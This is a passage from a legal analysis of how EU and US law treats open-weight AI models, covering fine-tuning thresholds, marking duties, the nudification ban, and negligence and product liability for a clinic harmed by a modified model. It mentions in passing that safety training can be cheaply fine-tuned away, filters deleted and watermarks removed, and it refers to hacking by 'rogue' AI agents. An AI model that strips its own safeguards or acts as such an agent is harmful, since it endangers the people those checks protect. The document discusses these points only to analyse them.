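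Suppose the lab's model has 30 billion weights and took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold for a modifier is then 10²⁴ operations. The volunteer trains it further on 200 million fragments of medical text, which takes 6 × 30 billion × 200 million, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The volunteer would need nearly 28,000 times as much computation to become a provider.

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a fallback, which for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The table adds two larger projects based on the same model.

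| Modification | Operations | Share of the original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider under the ordinary fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, 200 million fragments | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% | No | No |
| Hospital group, 1 trillion fragments | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6% | No | Yes |
| Software company, 6 trillion fragments | 1.08 × 10²⁴ | 36% | Yes | Yes |

If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. None of the three projects would reach it.

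The hospital group becomes a provider only because the lab did not disclose its training figures. The fallback threshold, which applies when those figures are unknown, is nearly always the lowest that the threshold could be for that class of model, so a modifier doesn't benefit from not knowing them. Anyone can count an open-weight model's weights, but the lab may keep the amount of training text secret. An exempt lab doesn't even have to draw up the technical file that would record its compute.

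The Commission accepts that few modifiers will reach the one-third threshold and describes its rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier that does reach it needs to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

Compute is a weak measure of the changes that matter most for safety. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and making a quantized copy takes almost no training. The Commission might still be able to treat someone who removes safeguards as a provider under the general test in the guidelines, since the removal might significantly change the model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells modifiers that they become providers "specifically when" they use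 more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission would have trouble punishing a volunteer who relied on that answer.

A hobbyist with no business behind the release could also make the more basic argument that they have not placed the model on the market. Under the Act, someone does that only by supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, although that can include giving it away.

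### Changing the purpose of a system

Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider takes over as provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Compute is irrelevant to this rule.

Suppose the volunteer publishes a complete chat program for general office work, and the clinic starts using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The clinic has not trained anything, but it has become the provider of a high-risk system. It will then have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment before using it. If the clinic instead builds its own triage system from the bare model, it is the provider from the start and doesn't need Article 25 to make it one. (A clinic that merely uses a high-risk system has a shorter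 list of duties as a deployer.)

The original provider is no longer responsible for the repurposed system but must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council made this duty more specific in July 2026. The original provider must share documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing. It can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This statement will probably become standard on download pages.

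Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplied its components. The exemption for publishers of open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires a lab to have an agreement with every company that builds its free model into a high-risk system, including companies it has never heard of. The Omnibus added a fine for breaking this rule. A company that wants to comply can write to the lab, but the lab has no way to contact unknown downloaders, so the Commission may have to accept standard terms on the download page as the written agreement.

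### Duties that assume continuing control

The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use. If the model has systemic risk, the lab must keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is on the market.

A lab can do part of this after publishing the weights. It still has its own copy, so it can test the model against newly discovered jailbreaks and warn people about what it finds. Reducing the risk is much harder, because a corrected version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

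Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, counted from when the lab learns that its model was involved. In the example, if a summary omits an allergy and nobody tells the lab, the lab has nothing to report, so it has not missed a deadline.

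Article 55 also requires cybersecurity protection for the model. For a closed model, this largely means preventing theft of the weights. Under the code of practice, a lab can stop protecting the weights once it has released them for public download.

The Commission can tell a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. An open-weight lab can withdraw a model by taking down its own page, and a repository can remove other copies. Nobody can recall a copy from a clinic's server or a private person's laptop unless the owner agrees.

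### Marking output when the user can remove the mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The duty began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

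This duty falls on the provider of a system, so a lab that publishes only weights doesn't directly have it. Someone who adds a program to turn those weights into a working image generator does.

A separate program can add the mark after the model makes a picture. The first public version of Stable Diffusion worked this way, and users could get unmarked pictures by deleting a line of code. A lab can instead train the model so that its pictures contain a hidden pattern. Deleting a line of code does not remove this pattern, although someone with the weights can often remove it through further training. How much a lab must do depends on what counts as technically feasible.

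The Commission published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). A lab that doesn't sign it can still comply in other ways.

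Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which seems to describe a draft, reports that makers of generative models were expected to provide marking themselves. An open-weight lab can do this most durably by putting the mark into the weights. Where marks are unreliable, as they often are in text, the draft allowed providers to rely on fingerprinting or logging instead. Logging means keeping a record of what the model generated and checking disputed text against it. A hosting operator can do this, but a lab has no record of what a downloaded model writes.

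If the volunteer removes the marking and republishes the image generator as a business, they are the provider of the new system and have the marking duty. The lab doesn't have to pursue the volunteer. California's SB 1000 is stricter on this point, since a lab that knew about the breach might have to act.

### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social media platform X, caused an international outcry by generating thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, proposed the ban in March 2026,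 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's original plan for the Omnibus did not include it.

A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make the banned material.
2. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

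#### A general image model

A lab that publishes a general image model has to worry about the second situation. The Act's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and output, and detecting abuse. Detecting abuse requires someone to watch the service, which the lab can't do once a user has downloaded the model. The lab can supply a prompt or output filter as a separate program with the model, but the user can switch it off.

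The lab must also allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass its safeguards without significant technical modification. Deleting a line of code seems to fall well short of that, so a lab that relies on a removable filter is taking a considerable risk. Removing sexual images from the training data would be safer, because the model then never learns much about them. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Many users complained that it was worse at drawing people, and a few weeks later the company loosened its filter on the training data.

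The lab's position is less clear when other people have published add-ons. A LoRA is a small file that changes how a model behaves, and a user can load one in seconds. Training a LoRA to undress people is arguably a significant modification that the lab shouldn't be responsible for. But a court could also consider that the user only had to download a second file. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027, so for now providers have to comply without final guidelines.

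#### A model modified for nudification

If the volunteer trains the lab's image model specifically to undress people, the system's purpose is to produce banned material, and adding a filter won't exempt it from the ban. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) says that someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for this purpose can fall under the ban, and that the usual open-source exemption doesn't protect them.

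Alexandersson is less certain that the ban covers weights on their own, because it concerns systems. The European Parliament and Council mention open releases when discussing how a provider should respond to abuse, which suggests that the ban covers at least a release that includes a program to run it. A bare LoRA file is harder to call a system, even though it may be the only part that anybody needs to add. It would be a serious gap if the volunteer could avoid the ban by leaving out a program that users can get elsewhere for free. A court might close that gap by treating the LoRA and the program it is made for as one system.

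A provider who learns that people are getting around the safeguards must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system. For an open release, this probably means taking down the faulty version and publishing a better one. The EU accepts that an open-weight lab can do less after release than a hosting operator, but it doesn't lower the standard for safeguards before release in the same way.

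The ban on use applies only to deployers who intend to make the forbidden material. It doesn't cover making it by accident or lawfully using a badly protected system. Alexandersson thinks the ban also covers private individuals, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity.

### Enforcement after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, but left the duties for models in place.

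| Rules | When they apply | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, Articles 53 to 55 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later; older models have until 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Transparency and marking, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026; marking by older systems since 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Nudification ban, Article 5 | Since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
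| High-risk uses such as hiring and triage | From 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

A large company faces whichever amount is higher, but for AI systems a small company faces whichever is lower, as Jarovsky notes. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million that sold a nudification app could therefore be fined at most €70,000 under the Act, although criminal law may also apply.

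Only the Commission supervises compliance with the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems made by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group. The Office can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and order them to preserve data. If they don't cooperate, it can charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay.

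National authorities are usually responsible for systems that people build on somebody else's open-weight model, and their readiness varies. In November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban, The Brussels Times reported. A national authority would also be responsible for the volunteer's system, and would first have to identify the volunteer.

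#### Reaching a provider outside the EU

The Act applies to providers who place models or systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Uploading a model to a public repository that Europeans can download from may count as placing it on that market.

A lab outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before it releases a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical file, and the AI Office can contact the representative instead of the lab. Ordinary open models are exempt, so the AI Office has no guaranteed contact in the EU for most open models from America or China.

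Large labs usually have European customers or offices, and a fine would threaten that business. A small foreign lab with no assets in the EU could ignore a fine unless a court in its home country enforced it. The Commission would then have to rely on keeping the model off the European market, mainly by getting repositories to remove it.

A foreign lab can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from its release. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a system for the European market should count as the model's provider. A European clinic that ignored the exclusion could become responsible for the copyright policy and the training summary of a model it didn't train. It couldn't practically write that summary, because only the lab knows what the training data contained.

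### California's abandoned shutdown duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill did not become law. It would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model before they started training it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as some expensive modified versions.

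Open-source developers feared that the shutdown requirement would make publishing weights impossible, since nobody can shut down a model on a stranger's computer. The legislature responded by narrowing the definition of a full shutdown. In the final bill, it meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled. A lab could have complied while copies it had published kept running elsewhere.

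Labs could have performed the narrower duty, but it did not cover copies they no longer controlled. Other parts of the bill would have mattered more for open-weight labs, requiring them to take reasonable care before release to prevent a model or its modified versions from causing catastrophic harm, and allowing the state to sue them if they failed. A lab that expected people to remove its safeguards would have had to consider that before publishing.

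Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and has no shutdown duty. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as a release, so covered open-weight labs must publish the report too.

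SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. As under Article 55, an open-weight lab may never discover the incident. The state can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot order a lab to withdraw a model under SB 53.

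## Who pays when a freely released model causes injury?

Suppose a hospital letter lists a penicillin allergy, but the clinic's software leaves it out of the summary and a doctor prescribes penicillin. The patient spends two weeks in intensive care. The patient can sue the clinic, but a careful lawyer will look for other defendants, starting with the lab that trained the software's model.

An injured person's claim would fall under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause to others. Most tort claims are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

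### A negligence claim against the lab

To win a negligence claim in the United States, an injured patient would have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it covers careless conduct even when nothing is sold. It can therefore apply to a lab that gives its model away.

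#### Duty

People ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Publishing a general model that clinics will foreseeably use seems to create such a risk.

The lab would ask the judge for an exception to the duty of care. Judges sometimes rule that a class of defendants owes no duty, because they don't want juries second-guessing ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, need not check whether a customer has a driving licence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to exempt developers completely from liability for foreseeable misuse and modification, though he leaves open how far their duty should extend.

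#### Breach

A jury would ask what a reasonably careful lab would have done. Because the lab cannot repair downloaded copies, most of the evidence would concern what it did before releasing the model. The patient's lawyer would ask whether the lab tested the model on medical text and whether it told users what it found.

Releasing a model can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangerous behaviour that no available precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 case in reply, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a lab that cannot make a very dangerous model safe may have to keep it private.

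That argument would not help the patient much. A jury would have to weigh the risk of missed allergies against the model's other benefits, including research that outsiders can do only with the weights. The lab could defend its decision to publish fairly easily, but it would have more trouble defending a failure to warn if its own tests had shown that the model dropped allergies from summaries.

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove by letting a case go to the jury whenever a model has clearly malfunctioned, even without other evidence of carelessness. This would help someone injured by a hosted model. In the example, however, the volunteer's version malfunctioned, which is weak evidence about how carefully the lab worked.

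#### Causation

The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the lab's carelessness. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest separating the effects of a model from those of a later modification by testing whether the unmodified model also produces the harmful output.

Suppose an expert gives the patient's letter to each version 1,000 times. The lab's version omits the allergy 4 times and the volunteer's version omits it 90 times. If the extra training only added omissions, that training caused 86 of the 90 omissions, or about 96%, and the claim against the lab will almost certainly fail. If the lab's version had omitted the allergy 80 times, 80 of the 90 omissions, or about 89%, would have happened without the extra training.

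The expert can do this without the lab's cooperation because both versions are public. With a hosted model, the operator may have replaced the version that caused the injury. The expert would still need to know the clinic's settings and whether it used a quantized copy.

The lab would also argue that it should not be liable for other people's mistakes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. A lab that publishes weights has no particular reason to distrust the volunteer, but it knows that some of the many strangers who modify its model will be careless. A court could give weight to either fact.

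The lab can still be liable for harm from a user's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the lab's conduct careless. Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to anthrax in 2008, holding that whoever possesses it must guard against theft and criminal misuse. The neighbour in the example would have a much weaker case, because the person at home could have written the threats without AI.

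Self-hosting can also make it impossible to show which model someone used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a lab a perverse incentive to publish a dangerous model instead of hosting it, because a host's logs could help a victim link the model to the injury. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can count the riskier form of release against the lab. Under strict liability, the lab's reasons for choosing that form of release would not matter.

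American judges sometimes relax the proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a hospital pharmacy told her to take too much of a drug. The overdose was careless because it risked such side effects, so the court allowed an inference that it had caused the disease. A victim who cannot identify the model that caused an injury has a harder problem, because the drug in *Zuchowicz* was known.

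#### Loss

The patient can claim medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. Negligence law gives much less protection against purely financial or emotional harm. If the error had only forced the clinic to spend a week rechecking its summaries, the clinic would usually recover nothing from the lab in negligence, even without a disclaimer in the licence. The neighbour who was frightened but not physically hurt would also struggle to recover damages.

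Ramakrishnan proposes to fill part of this gap by requiring labs to take care not to release AI agents that commit what would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This duty would cover an agent that defrauds a customer on its own initiative. It is less clear that it would help the neighbour, because a person decided to make the threats and used the model as a tool.

The patient's best case against the lab is therefore quite narrow. The patient would argue that the lab's own version of the model leaves out allergies, that ordinary testing would have revealed this, and that the lab published the model without a warning.

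### Why strict product liability fits a free download poorly

Under strict product liability, a business can be liable for an injury caused by its defective product even if it was careful. The rules for defective designs are often closer to negligence, but they can still help the injured person. In California, for instance, once that person proves that a product's design caused the harm, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

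American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that Character.AI's chatbot was a product. In litigation over social media, a federal judge in California treated some design features as products, while a state judge there held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue.

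Product liability is also harder to apply to a free model because it covers those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. A company can meet this condition without charging, for example by handing out free samples to promote its business. Ramakrishnan thinks a lab arguably meets it by publishing a model to increase demand for something else it sells. If the lab has no such motive, he thinks product liability is almost certainly unavailable. A company could therefore face a product liability claim over a defective model when a university that published an equally defective one would not.

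Courts could remove this difference by ignoring the commercial motive. But product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could then be liable for a defect the original lab created. Ramakrishnan expects that judges would have to keep making exceptions to avoid such results.

He also finds the tests for a defective design awkward to apply, because a developer doesn't choose each weight and the real complaint may be that it tested too little before release. A model can also be dangerous without being defective. One that excels at finding security flaws may work exactly as its maker intended, and publishing it may still be careless.

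Catherine Sharkey, the best-known supporter of product liability for AI, answers that a court can consider a developer's data and testing in a product claim. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different uses of AI and types of harm need different liability rules. Ramakrishnan is open to product liability as an addition to negligence, but his objections show that a person injured by a free model will often need a negligence claim.

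### Should the law exempt people who give code away?

People who write free software have rarely had to pay for the damage it causes. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) attributes this to licence terms and the ideology of open source, and adds that contributors are hard to sue because they are unpaid, scattered and often anonymous.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that an exemption for open-source AI would revive the discredited immunity of charities. American courts used to protect charitable hospitals from patients' negligence claims, partly to preserve money donors had given for the poor. Most states abandoned this rule during the twentieth century because patients needed compensation whether or not the hospital made a profit, and hospitals could buy insurance. In Choi's view, good intentions and public benefits don't remove the usual reasons for requiring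 care.

Choi's other comparison is with donated food. Courts gave donors no special treatment, but legislatures later gave them limited protection from liability. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who give apparently wholesome food to charities in good faith, unless they act with gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

Under a similar rule for code, the volunteer in the example would probably not be liable for failing to notice that extra training had damaged the model's handling of allergies. If several clinics had reported missing allergies and the volunteer had left the page unchanged, a court might find gross negligence.

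The charity comparison fits a wealthy lab better than the volunteer, who cannot spread the cost of a lawsuit over thousands of customers. The food comparison is also limited, because one spoiled donation affects the people who eat it, while any number of people can copy a faulty model. That copying makes care more valuable, but it also exposes whoever released the model to far more claims.

#### Objections to liability

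Supporters of open models worry that liability would discourage people from publishing. The research institute Stanford HAI warned in a 2023 brief that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a similar case against proposals in California, New York and other states to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. The number of volunteers who would stop publishing is hard to estimate because courts have rarely held one liable, but volunteers who earn nothing from a model have little reason to accept even a small risk of financial ruin.

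A related objection is that the public would lose useful models. Ramakrishnan makes this objection to strict liability, which requires a developer to pay for all the harm even though other people receive much of the benefit. This gap is especially large for a lab that charges nothing. Some supporters of strict liability would correct it with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to remove any useful ability that might lead to a claim. Negligence avoids most of this problem because a jury can consider the benefits.

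Open developers also object that they cannot control what happens after publication, which is a good reason not to blame them for failing to repair copies on other people's computers. But it doesn't excuse careless testing before release.

One alternative is to make companies check any free code they put into their products. Choi thinks placing the whole burden on them is impractical, given how people build and maintain software.

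#### Liability shields graded by risk

A legislature could protect publishers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Public Knowledge (2024), an American consumer group, proposed such a safe harbour for open models that go through testing and certification. ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the group wanted developers of closed models to bear greater responsibilities. The think tank R Street argued instead that any rules should treat open and closed models alike.

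Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers a safe harbour for companies that follow industry best practices. Ball prefers a system in which developers and business customers share risks by contract and developers get a shield against tort claims. Such contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a lab that publishes weights has no continuing relationship with most of its users and no fees to fund that compensation.

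A graded liability shield could treat volunteers who release models like food donors, making them liable only for gross negligence. A lab whose model might help with a serious cyberattack could get protection only after independent testing. This would address much of the concern about volunteers without excusing the most dangerous releases. It would be hard to apply to modified models, though, because tests of the lab's version reveal little about a version someone else has trained further.

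### Liability bills in the United States

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exception for free models, but the injured person still has to prove the rest of the claim.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles. Liability for an open model would depend largely on whether judges read product liability's traditional requirement of commercial distribution into the new law.

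Senators returned to the subject in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. For open weights, the government would have to do so before publication. A duty that the commerce secretary enforces would not, by itself, compensate the patient.

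On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should face product liability standards, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

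The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Someone who runs an agent at home is its operator in the ordinary sense of the word. An open-weight lab's position is less clear, because it may have supplied only the model while somebody else wrote the program that turned it into an agent. If "developer" includes the lab, it could face claims over agents it has never seen.

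In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. AI Frontiers describes other, bipartisan plans in Congress under which only low-risk frontier models could be licensed for open release, and argues that the plans would make it a crime to upload or even download others.

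None of these federal proposals has become law. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

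According to Hacker and Holweg, it covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to consumer property, and the loss or corruption of consumer data. Discrimination and damage to reputation remain matters for other laws.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the activity commercial. So does requiring personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

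A company that publishes a free model to attract customers to a paid service could lose the product liability directive's exclusion for free and open-source software, even though it keeps its exemption under the AI Act. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product security law, treats software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform for earning money from other services. A court might take the same view under the directive. The company would also have to show that its model is free and open-source software, which is doubtful if the licence restricts how the model can be used or the company publishes only the weights.

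#### The injury after a free download

Suppose a university lab publishes the original model under an open licence, and the volunteer modifies it as a hobby. A clinic in the EU downloads the volunteer's version, connects it to its own records and uses it to summarise letters. The patient then suffers the allergic reaction.

The patient has no claim under the directive against the university or the volunteer, because neither supplied the model in the course of a commercial activity. Hacker and Holweg explain that someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market, which a hobbyist generally doesn't do.

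The clinic may itself count as a manufacturer, since the directive's definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. Whether it does would depend on how much it built. A clinic that wrote software to extract, summarise and file its letters is more likely to qualify than one that only opened the model in an existing program.

#### The injury from a paid product

If a company puts the same volunteer's model into a letter-summarising program and sells it to the clinic for €200 a month, the company is the manufacturer of the whole product, including the free model. It is liable to the patient even if it did not know that the way the volunteer trained the model had caused the fault.

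The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
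- Once the patient has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. In this case the letter listed the allergy and the summary did not, so the patient could argue that the malfunction was obvious. The company might reply that the summary is information, which is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, in a case about a newspaper that printed harmful health advice. The argument would probably not succeed here, because the clinic bought a program to summarise letters and the program failed at that task.

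The company could not avoid liability to the patient by showing that the doctor should also have read the original letter, or by relying on a disclaimer. It might want to recover its costs from the volunteer, but the directive excludes the volunteer and so gives the company no claim against them. The model's licence probably contains a disclaimer too.

The EU has therefore placed much of the burden on commercial users of free code, the approach Choi considers impractical. One advantage is that the patient can sue an identifiable business with revenue. The business can also test the model for its particular use before selling it, although a small company may struggle to find a fault that appears in only a few of every hundred summaries.

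#### National law and the withdrawn directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the patient generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

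If the model was downloaded for free, an injured patient may have to rely on national tort law, which usually requires proof of fault. In some countries, including Germany, breaking a law that protects individuals can support a claim for damages. Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act such a law, but it imposes few duties that an exempt open-weight lab could breach.

A German court ruled in 2013 that Google had to take reasonable steps against defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Under similar reasoning, an open-weight lab that learned its model omits allergies might have to post a warning and correct the copy it offers for download.

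The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims by making evidence easier to obtain and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving what Hacker and Holweg describe as a significant gap, particularly in enforcement. The gap matters most for people injured by free models, because they cannot use the easier rules on proof that apply to commercial products.

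### When the person responsible cannot pay

Suppose the person at home goes from writing threats to setting fire to the neighbour's house, after using the model to plan the attack. The neighbour is badly burned and wins a judgment for $500,000, but the attacker has $3,000, and home insurance rarely covers deliberate harm.

If the lab took reasonable care, it owes the injured neighbour nothing. The neighbour has to rely on their own insurance and on public compensation for crime victims, which American states usually cap. The neighbour would then bear most of the loss, even though everyone agrees who caused it.

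If the lab was careless and its carelessness contributed to the attack, the amount it owes depends on how the state divides responsibility. Suppose a jury assigns the lab 10% of the blame for the neighbour's $500,000 loss. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the lab owes $50,000. Some states instead make a defendant who carelessly failed to guard against a specific crime responsible for the criminal's share too, so the lab could owe the full $500,000. That rule gives the neighbour a much better chance of compensation, but it also makes the lab liable for the crimes of users it has never met.

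The new EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up or use compensation schemes when no business is liable for a defective product or the liable business is insolvent. A separate EU law requires compensation schemes for victims of violent crime.

A lab may also be unable to pay for a large enough harm. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability then gives it too little reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it owns. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The table shows the developer's expected costs under strict liability.

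| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

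The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a developer that cares only about money would choose the basic one. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe no damages. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million in total with that programme, less than the $60 million with the basic one.

Ramakrishnan believes that negligence liability would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this for a developer acting only in its own interest. With no safety programme, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid liability. Regulators would have to require the extra safety work before release, and Ramakrishnan does conclude that tort law needs to be combined with such regulation.

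Insurance could provide more money for victims. In the same Hyperdimensional essay, Ball suggests that collective schemes like the one for nuclear power might eventually cover catastrophic AI risks. A nuclear plant can pay premiums every year it operates, but an open-weight lab would probably have to buy its insurance before releasing the model, at a price that allowed for every later copy and modification.

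## What duties fall on an organisation that runs its own model?

The patient with the penicillin allergy will probably sue the clinic first, because it employed the doctor, chose the volunteer's model and has insurance. The clinic would owe the patient the same care if a host ran the model on its servers, but the host would then do part of the work and might bear part of the cost.

### What the clinic gives up

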